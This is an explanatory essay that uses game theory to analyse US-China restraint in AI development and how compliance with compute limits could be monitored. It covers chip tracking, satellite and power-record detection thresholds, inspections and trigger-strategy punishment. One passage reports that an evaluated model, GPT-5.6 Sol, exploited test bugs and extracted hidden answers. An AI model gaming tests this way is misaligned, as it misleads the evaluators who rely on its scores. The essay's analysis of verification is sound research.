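# Self-enforcing cooperation under imperfect monitoring of AI development

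## The game between rival AI states

Self-enforcing cooperation is cooperation that each party keeps up because it expects to lose by breaking it, without a court or police force to compel anyone. Economists worked out much of the theory for cartels. Firms that secretly agree to keep prices high cannot sue a member that undercuts the rest, so each member keeps to the agreement because it expects undercutting to start a price war. Rival states that agree to limit an arms race are in a similar position. In both cases, monitoring is the hard part. Firms and states often learn what their rivals are doing late, through unreliable signs, or not at all, and a threat to retaliate deters little if cheating may go unseen.

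The United States and China are the most important states in AI. Some researchers want them to limit AI development because they fear that a race would end in war or in AI systems that nobody can control. Here, restraint means keeping AI development within an agreed or tacitly understood limit, and racing means developing AI as fast as possible and ignoring the limit.

No authority above the two states can hold them to such a limit. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or the use of force, but the United States and China each have a veto there. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Either government could also leave a treaty. A limit would therefore last only as long as each government judged that keeping it was better than breaking it, given how it expected the other to react. Companies build most advanced AI, so each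 government would also have to enforce the limit on its own firms, which it could do through its courts and police. Game theorists usually leave out this domestic step and treat each state as a single player.

### One round of the game

Suppose each state chooses every six months whether to restrain or race. The payoffs below are invented, and their order matters most. The row state's payoff comes first in each cell.

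| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 1, 1 | -0.5, 1.5 |
| **Race** | 1.5, -0.5 | 0, 0 |

If both states show restraint, each gets a payoff of 1, because they avoid the dangers and expense of a race. If both race, each gets 0. If only one races, it gets 1.5 because it pulls ahead, and the rival that kept its word gets -0.5 because it falls behind.

If its rival restrains itself, a state gets 1.5 from racing and 1 from restraint. If its rival races, the state gets 0 from racing and -0.5 from restraint. Racing is better by 0.5 either way, so the state does not need to predict its rival's choice. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 0, when each could have had 1 if both had restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise made beforehand does not help, because it does not change the payoffs.

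### What repetition changes

Governments face this choice repeatedly, so each has something to lose. How much it has to lose depends on the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a payoff next period is worth today. The calculations that follow use 0.9 and six-month periods, so a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes in six months and about 0.35 if it comes in five years.

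Suppose for now that each side always sees immediately what the other has done, and that both follow a grim trigger strategy, restraining until one of them races and then racing forever. A state that keeps to the limit gets 1 in every period, which has a present value of 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10. A state that cheats gets 1.5 once and 0 in every later period, so cheating leaves it much worse off.

It stays a bad deal for states that are far less patient. Cheating gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in each later period, and those later losses are worth δ/(1 - δ) today, where δ is the discount factor. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the lowest discount factor at which restraint holds:

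(1.5 - 1)/(1.5 - 0) = 1/3

The numerator is the gain from cheating. The denominator is a state's payoff in the period when it cheats minus its payoff in a period when both states race.

The discount factor can also represent the probability that the game continues. On that reading, a state that cares about the future as much as the present would still restrain itself unless it saw a two-in-three chance, every six months, that the rivalry was about to end for good. Retaliation also doesn't need to be permanent. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that cheated would lose 0.9 from a single period of punishment, more than the 0.5 it gained by cheating.

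Repetition does not guarantee restraint, though. If each state expects the other to race in every period, racing is the best reply, so mutual racing is just as self-enforcing as cooperation. Talks and treaties can help both sides come to expect restraint instead. Repetition also stops working if both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so both race in it. Since they will race in the final round whatever happens before it, cheating in the second-to-last round also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

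### How monitoring fails

Two patient states can easily sustain restraint if monitoring is perfect. Most of the difficulty comes from imperfect monitoring, which can take several forms.

An alarm, meaning a signal that a rival may have cheated, can go off when nobody has. If this happens in 5% of the periods in which both sides comply, two honest states would face a false alarm about once every ten years. Under permanent retaliation, the first one would end their cooperation.

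The opposite error is a violation that goes undetected. If the detection rate is 0.5 per period, a state that cheats for one period has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection, and a state that cheats for two consecutive periods has a one-in-four chance. Missed violations reduce the expected punishment for cheating.

How strongly an alarm suggests cheating depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Here it is 0.5/0.05 = 10, so an alarm is ten times as likely after cheating as after compliance. Even so, a government that had put the chance of cheating at one in ten would put it at only about 53% after an alarm.

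Delayed detection is a separate problem. Even if a violation is always discovered eventually, the violator receives 1.5 in every period until then, and by that point it may have a lead that no response can undo.

Finally, the two sides may not see the same evidence. Monitoring is public if both observe the same signal, such as an inspector's report, and private if each has only its own, such as intercepted messages or a source inside a laboratory. A state that acts on private evidence may be unable to show it to anyone without losing the source. A rival that knows it is innocent then sees an unprovoked breach and has its own reason to retaliate. Even a public alarm may not reveal which party caused it, and an innocent state may have no way to prove that it did not cheat.

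### The dispute over the payoffs

The analysis above assumes that racing alone has a payoff of 1.5, more than mutual restraint. Some writers think racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If they are right, neither state would be tempted to race while the other held back, and there would be nothing to punish.

The case for racing is that the first state to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage over every other state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in 2024. That year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority, and a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. If the advantage is that large, a state cannot tolerate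 a rival gaining it, so it should race whatever the rival does.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, and assumes that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. It argues that these premises count against racing to build it. A nuclear-armed rival that saw its deterrent about to become useless would have reason to attack data centres and chip plants before the project was finished. A system able to overpower any army would also be especially dangerous to lose control of, and the sudden jump in capability needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which in the United States could end the liberal democracy the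 project was meant to defend.

A state that takes these dangers seriously would rather see both sides hold back than win the race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In their numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state that held back gets 0. (Their printed table, read with the row player's payoff first, swaps the 2 and the 0. This is almost certainly a slip, because it would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their own definition.) Racing is now the best choice only for a state that expects its rival to race. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

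The argument is a good one against somebody who holds both premises, but there are at least three places to resist it.

Which game the rival states are playing depends partly on the size of the risk. Suppose that racing alone is worth 1.5 if it goes well and -10 if it ends in disaster, while mutual restraint is worth 1. Racing alone then has a lower expected value than mutual restraint once the probability of disaster passes about 4%. A government that puts the risk at 1% is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 10% is in a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they hold that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would be enough to create a trust dilemma. The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and neither can see the other's estimate.

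Katzke and Futerman's argument also assumes a sudden, decisive advantage. They say that if capabilities improve gradually, other states will probably keep up and nobody will gain a decisive lead. But if a state in a gradual race can get somewhat better software, weapons and drugs each year by ignoring a limit, at modest risk, it faces the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and the paper's argument does not cover that case.

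Third, the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman describe is a loss for citizens, but perhaps not for the leaders who make the decisions, because they would hold that power.

Fear of a rival can also lead a state to build superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it regards as equally bad. The United States therefore builds, even though human survival is at stake. Confidence that China will hold back could change its mind, so monitoring matters under either set of payoffs. It has to reassure states in a trust dilemma and deter them from cheating in a prisoner's dilemma. Deterrence is harder, so a limit that holds with the temptation payoff set at 1.5 should hold more easily if Katzke and Futerman are right that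 the game is a trust dilemma.

### Proposed limits and the state of diplomacy

The most relevant proposals would cap the computing power available for AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a treaty of this type called Plan A. Draft treaties of this type set their limits in arithmetic operations or numbers of chips. Other authors have called for a single international project to build superintelligence, or for a worldwide moratorium on it.

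Governments have shown little interest in such cooperation. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies, now including Amodei, called for slower development, and nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to make a slowdown possible. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, wrote that President Trump had indicated he was not interested and that China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer thought Beijing's position might change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the game, such evidence would lower the payoff from racing alone.

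Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The next day, however, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI to begin in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the dialogue should let the two sides exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before the leaders met again, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*,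 2026).

That meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced statements of intent. Trump said that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the phrase meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The most concrete result, which Bessent announced the next day, was an understanding that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. He distinguished this from the competition over AI itself, in which he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week,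 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent's account of the trip did not mention a session of the November dialogue.

An incident channel could help a future agreement by giving each state a way to raise suspicions before acting on them and to explain events that might otherwise look like cheating. But each side decides for itself what to report, and neither has accepted a limit on development that the other could detect it exceeding. As of early December 2026, the two countries have no binding limit on AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

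## What rivals can observe of each other's AI development

Without outside inspectors, each government would have to find out for itself whether the other was keeping to a limit. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories, sit in large buildings and use a lot of electricity. A rival can look for the chips, the buildings and the electricity use. Research ideas and unreleased models leave far fewer traces, so a limit on hardware is easier to monitor than a limit on research.

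*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a computing site has to be to escape detection by outsiders. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

### Chip production and ownership

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a treaty body could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They assessed only technical feasibility, not commercial or legal obstacles. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and the count would be incomplete unless Beijing opened those plants to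 monitors.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that about a million chips are unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That many chips would be enough for several very large secret sites.

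Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The sites in Epoch's catalogue of data centres hold only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch was looking for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably locate more of them. Most of the gaps probably have innocent explanations, such as resale or a small cloud company keeping its purchases private, so an untraced batch of chips is weak evidence of cheating.

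Governments already check chip buyers to enforce export controls but struggle to do it well. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* found that, as of July 2026, a small budget and outdated technology were limiting the US bureau responsible. It judged that even the $450 million requested for the bureau in 2027 would not fully close the gap.

### Satellite images and power records

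Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so observers can identify a data centre from above by its cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. This is unusual for a building that size. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show that the cooling equipment of smaller data centres resembles that of ordinary buildings.

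| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed the four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection gets much worse below that size. If a state is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site of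 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

They acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Clymer's sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that range the program begins to fail. The estimate for concealed sites is even more uncertain.

Rivals can also look for data centres in electricity records. A data centre draws about the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But there are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, most of them presumably doing nothing that a limit would forbid. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States alone. A 0.1 MW site could not be picked out from millions of ordinary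 customers. A rival would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records. Satellite images and power records both become uninformative at about the same site size, so combining them helps less with small sites than with large ones.

Whether an undetected site matters depends on the limit on training compute. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the times given here assume that training uses 40% of that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably find, could reach that limit in about a month. Two other proposals, by Anthony Aguirre and by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. The same site would need about 80 years to reach that, and even a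 site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need more than nine months.

A loose limit is therefore much easier to monitor, but it also permits more dangerous systems. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the problem to grow because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so the limit would have to fall as well.

### Inspections of declared sites

If a state declares a site and admits inspectors, the inspectors can learn far more than they could from satellite images. They could count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared computations to check the results. They could also require that any hardware they couldn't verify be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this regime to work even under a low limit, because it monitors each chip individually.

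AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for sites that inspectors know about, but detecting a run at an undeclared site depends entirely on other signals.

Inspections can also raise false suspicions. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A state that kept inspectors out of part of a building might be hiding a forbidden training run, or it might be protecting a military secret unrelated to the limit.

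States have failed to agree on inspections before. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some events would need an on-site inspection. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, not the result of technical calculations. There were other disputes too, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

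The United States and China are not close to agreeing on inspections of AI sites. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) doubted that even the incident channel, then still a proposal, would work better than earlier direct lines. They recalled that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Even if the channel worked, each state would be reporting on itself, and according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

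### Intelligence

Spies, intercepted messages and whistleblowers can reveal plans and research as well as buildings, but the public cannot know how much because agencies keep their successes secret. Intercepting traffic outside a building reveals little of a training run, because most of the data passes between chips inside. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but not search a country. Small sites also employ fewer people who might talk.

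Intelligence agencies can also report violations that have not occurred. In 2002 US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but after the invasion inspectors found no stockpiles. With AI, a source might exaggerate, or an agency might mistake a secret but permitted military project for a violation.

Intelligence is also hard to use in public. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms of training their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Lim and Kok reported that China called the accusation "groundless". If one state accused another of breaking a limit on AI development and the other denied it, other states would likewise have to decide whom to believe.

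### Released models

Once a company releases a model, a rival can test it without permission. The results give a lower bound on what the company could build by then, but they do not reveal how much computation it used or what it has kept back.

Testing is also getting less reliable. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that public models were improving quickly at tasks relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Cheating is one difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test or extracted hidden answers. It did so more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools, and its score depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

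A surprisingly strong model would be poor evidence of cheating on a compute limit. A laboratory might have found a better algorithm, distilled a rival's model, or let its own model spend longer on each answer, which Daley notes can add new abilities without a new training run. If states punished each other based on capability alone, they would sometimes punish a state whose researchers had only found a better algorithm.

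### Research and unreleased models

Rivals can detect a training site more easily than a new research idea or a finished model, because the site stays in one place and gives off heat. A new idea may be known to a dozen people, who can test it on a few chips among thousands of ordinary experiments. A finished model is a file that can be stored on the same machines that serve customers, and completing it doesn't change the building.

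Companies have recently let outside evaluators examine some of their AI development, but even these evaluators can remain uncertain about how fast it is moving. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A rival state, with no interviews or internal data, would presumably be much less certain.

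According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so publishing it would not have given readers a definite answer.

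What a company says publicly and privately can differ in ways that matter near a threshold. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

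Evaluators also depend on what a company chooses to give them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. One complaint was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it did not redact anything. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's text for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

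Some AI companies have become more open to outside evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but they could redact information about themselves or leave without anyone announcing it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes letting METR and three other groups work on site from November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

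METR's evaluators were trying to answer harder questions than many treaties would require. An inspector checking a compute limit needs to know how many operations a cluster performed, but not how dangerous a model is or how fast research is moving. METR's experience is therefore a much stronger warning against limits on research than against limits on computing.

### The cost of being seen

Anthropic withheld evidence because competitors might learn from it. States have a more serious version of this problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that it explains most failures to limit arms, including failures in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. A state will accept a limit only if it can see enough to be confident that its rival is complying, but the necessary inspections may also reveal where the rival is weak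 and what to strike in a war. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot make a deal, even if both would be better off with the limit.

How often monitoring exposes sensitive information depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe compared missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise from a distance, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI computing between the two. A large cluster is easy to spot, but working out what it is doing could show a rival how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A list of declared data centres would also help anyone planning sabotage. Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

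Daley argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. If a state gives inspectors less data because it fears what they might infer, they are less certain that it is complying. The other government's domestic critics then use this doubt to demand more access, which makes the first state more fearful. Better analysis can extract more from limited data, but the inspected state then worries about what else that analysis could reveal, including from data that a rival stores now and examines years later.

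This is a plausible account of how negotiations could fail, but Daley has no case in AI to test it against, and the cycle might end if a state decided that the added reassurance was worth a little more exposure. The argument is weakest if inspectors can confirm compliance without learning anything else, which privacy-preserving verification is meant to allow.

Rivals could check a narrow claim, for example that a cluster stayed below a limit, while the weights and training data remain secret. Dong, of Tsinghua University, says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptographers can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends combining such checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits, so that verification can still work if one of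 them fails.

Harack and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They thought verification for AI in data centres was possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Harack repeated in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

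Daley accepts that such tools could reduce the exposure. He cites tests that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that the methods would hold up across a whole treaty against a hostile state. A proof about a declared computation also cannot rule out chips that a state never declared. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers writing for the Safe AI Forum, are similarly cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods as complementary, but say that these vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The tools' designers have a good case that the conflict between assurance and secrecy can be reduced, but nobody has yet shown that it can be reduced enough for Washington and Beijing.

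### Detection and false alarm rates

Clymer provides the strongest available figure, which is for satellite images of unconcealed sites. For sites above 10 MW, a detection rate close to 1 is reasonable. Below 10 MW, all four sites were missed, which suggests a low rate but does not prove one, since a method that found half of such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Both figures measure detection when a program has an image of the right place. A government would also have to search a whole country, so its chance of catching a violation in any six-month period could be lower.

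No one has measured how often concealed sites are detected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites in the range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and this range cannot be converted into a probability. Inspections might catch nearly every violation at declared sites, but no state has tried them on AI.

The false alarm rate is even less certain, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report one. If a country has 500 lawful sites that could be mistaken for a forbidden one, keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% per period requires each site to set one off only about once in 10,000 periods. Satellite images and power records are unlikely to be that precise by themselves. Inspectors who could visit suspicious sites might bring the rate that low by clearing up most suspicions before either government treated them as alarms.

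An alarm might carry almost no information about whether a laboratory has broken a limit on research speed. If evaluators inside a company cannot confidently tell a 1.3-fold speed-up from a 3-fold one, a laboratory just over a 2-fold limit will set off alarms about as often as one just under it, so the likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

The running example's rates, 0.5 for detection and 0.05 for false alarms, are therefore guesses. A detection rate of 0.5 is probably too low for an unconcealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents and too high for a secret research programme. A false alarm rate of 0.05 might be achievable with inspections but is probably optimistic without them.

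## How a noisy alarm triggers a punishment phase

Cheating would go unpunished if governments ignored alarms, but permanent retaliation would end cooperation at the first false alarm. Economists developed an intermediate strategy for cartels, in which members respond to every alarm but only for a fixed time.

### A cartel that sees only prices

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models several firms that sell an identical product. Each firm chooses its output, and the market price depends on total output and on demand, which varies at random. No firm can see the others' output or the level of demand, so a low price could mean that a firm has secretly overproduced or that demand is weak.

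The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces a small quota, which keeps prices high. If the price falls below the trigger, all of them go back to ordinary competition for a set number of periods and then return to their quotas. This price war hurts every member, because the firms cannot tell from the market price who was responsible.

A firm that exceeds its quota earns more straight away, but its extra output pushes the price down and makes a price war more likely. The scheme works if the added risk costs the firm at least as much as the extra sales bring in. Green and Porter give the example of an industry where prices are set weekly and each week there is a 2.5% chance that the price falls low enough to trigger a price war. Its members would fight a ten-week price war about once a year. Green and Porter chose these numbers to resemble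 Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

### Price wars without cheating

If the scheme works, no firm ever exceeds its quota. Every member can work out that the others have no reason to, so when the price drops below the trigger, they all know that weak demand was the cause, but they still fight the price war.

Fighting a price war is rational even when the firms believe no one cheated, for two reasons. First, once a price war has begun, each firm expects the others to compete, so competing is its own best response. Second, if the firms skipped price wars whenever they believed everyone was innocent, they would never fight, because they would always believe it. A firm could then exceed its quota without risk, so cooperation requires price wars even when the cause was bad luck.

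In this model, sudden collapses in price are a normal part of a working cartel, though economists had previously tended to read them as a sign that the cartel was falling apart. Firms that can observe each other perfectly don't need these collapses. If firms divide a market by territory, for instance, each would quickly notice a rival selling in its area, so nobody would try it and no price war would occur.

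By the same logic, two governments developing AI would have to race for a while after an alarm, despite the dangers, even though each believed that the other had complied. They would be tempted to agree to cancel the punishment, and a government that expected this would be less deterred from cheating.

Governments can call off the punishment in response to new evidence without weakening deterrence, provided that a guilty state could not have produced the same evidence. For example, inspectors might visit a suspicious building and find that it is a cold store. The inspection makes the alarm more accurate. The governments must not call off the punishment merely because they trust each other.

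Punishing innocent members causes losses in other agreements as well as in cartels. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on how strong incentives can be in any repeated game with imperfect monitoring, whether or not the players see the same signals. The limit depends on how patient the players are, how precise the monitoring is and how much payoffs vary when everyone follows the agreement. If compliant states never lose anything under an agreement, noisy monitoring cannot deter cheating.

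### The value of restraint with false alarms

In the AI version of the model, a signal that both states see, such as an inspector's report, replaces the market price, and a fixed number of periods of racing, P, replaces the price war. Both states show restraint until an alarm, race for P periods, and then return to restraint. The false alarm rate is a, the detection rate is d and the discount factor is δ.

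Let V be the present value of the arrangement to a state at the start of a period of restraint. If both comply, the state gets 1 in that period. With probability 1 - a there is no alarm, and the next period starts with the same prospects, which are worth δV today. With probability a there is an alarm. The state then gets 0 for P periods before restraint resumes, so its prospects are worth only δ^(P+1) V today. Adding these up:

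V = 1 + (1 - a)δV + aδ^(P+1) V

The difference between the two prospects is the cost of one punishment phase, K:

K = δV - δ^(P+1) V = δ(1 - δ^P)V

The first equation can therefore also be written as V = 1 + δV - aK. A compliant state gets 1, keeps its future, and pays K with probability a. Solving for V gives:

V = 1/(1 - δ + aδ(1 - δ^P))

Multiplying V by 1 - δ gives the average payoff per period, which would be 1 if restraint were never interrupted and 0 if the states always raced. Green and Porter derived the same equation for their firms, with the profits of ordinary competition in place of the payoff of 0 from racing.

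With a discount factor of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, a two-period punishment gives V = 1/(0.1 + 0.05 × 0.171), or about 9.21, an average of 0.92. Permanent punishment gives an average of only 0.69. Both states comply in either case, so the whole shortfall comes from false alarms.

### How long the punishment has to be

The shortest punishment would be best if the states could be trusted to comply. They comply only if cheating doesn't pay. A state that cheats for one period gains 0.5, and it raises the chance of punishment from a to d. Cheating is unprofitable if:

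(d - a)K ≥ 0.5

In a repeated game of this kind, it is enough to check whether a player could ever gain by cheating for one period and then returning to the agreement. If not, the player can't gain by cheating in more periods either.

In the running example, cheating raises the chance of punishment by 0.45. One period of racing lowers a state's payoff by about 0.86, so a state that cheats expects to lose 0.45 × 0.86, or about 0.39, which is less than the 0.5 it gains. Two periods lower its payoff by about 1.58, so the expected loss rises to about 0.71, more than the gain from cheating. With perfect monitoring, one period of punishment was enough to deter cheating.

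A punishment phase of two periods lasts one year. A false alarm would occur after about ten years of restraint on average, so the states would spend roughly one year in eleven racing, which may be tolerable. The arrangement gets much worse as detection becomes less reliable, as the following calculations show for a false alarm rate of 0.05.

| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Periods of racing needed | Average value kept | Share of time spent racing |
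|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.92 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 3 | 0.89 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 0.83 | 23% |
| 0.15 | 3 | 13 | 0.75 | 39% |
| 0.13 | 2.6 | No length is enough | 0 | 100% |

With a detection rate of 0.15, every alarm has to bring six and a half years of racing. Below about 0.131, even permanent racing fails. To see why, put the formula for V into the condition for deterrence, which becomes:

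δ(1 - δ^P) ≥ 0.5(1 - δ)/(d - 1.5a)

A longer punishment raises the left side, but never above δ. Setting it equal to δ gives the lowest detection rate at which any punishment of this kind can work:

d = 1.5a + 0.5(1 - δ)/δ = 0.075 + 0.056 = 0.131

Over five years, a state that cheated continuously at a detection rate of 0.13 would have a three-in-four chance of setting off an alarm, but a state that complied would still have a 40% chance of suffering the same punishment because of a false alarm. Complying doesn't reduce the risk of punishment enough to justify the 0.5 that a state gives up in every period.

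More false alarms do similar damage. If they occurred in 20% of periods and the detection rate stayed at 0.5, the states would need to race for four periods after each alarm and would keep only 0.62. Without inspections, two states may get closer to 0.62 than to 0.92. They could not sustain restraint this way if they tried to limit research speed, because an alarm would be almost as likely after compliance as after cheating.

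Governments would also have to choose P without knowing the detection rate. Two periods of racing deter cheating only if the rate is at least 0.37. If both governments chose two periods assuming a rate of 0.5, but one privately knew that the rate for its own hidden sites was 0.3, that government could profit by cheating.

### The loss that patience cannot remove

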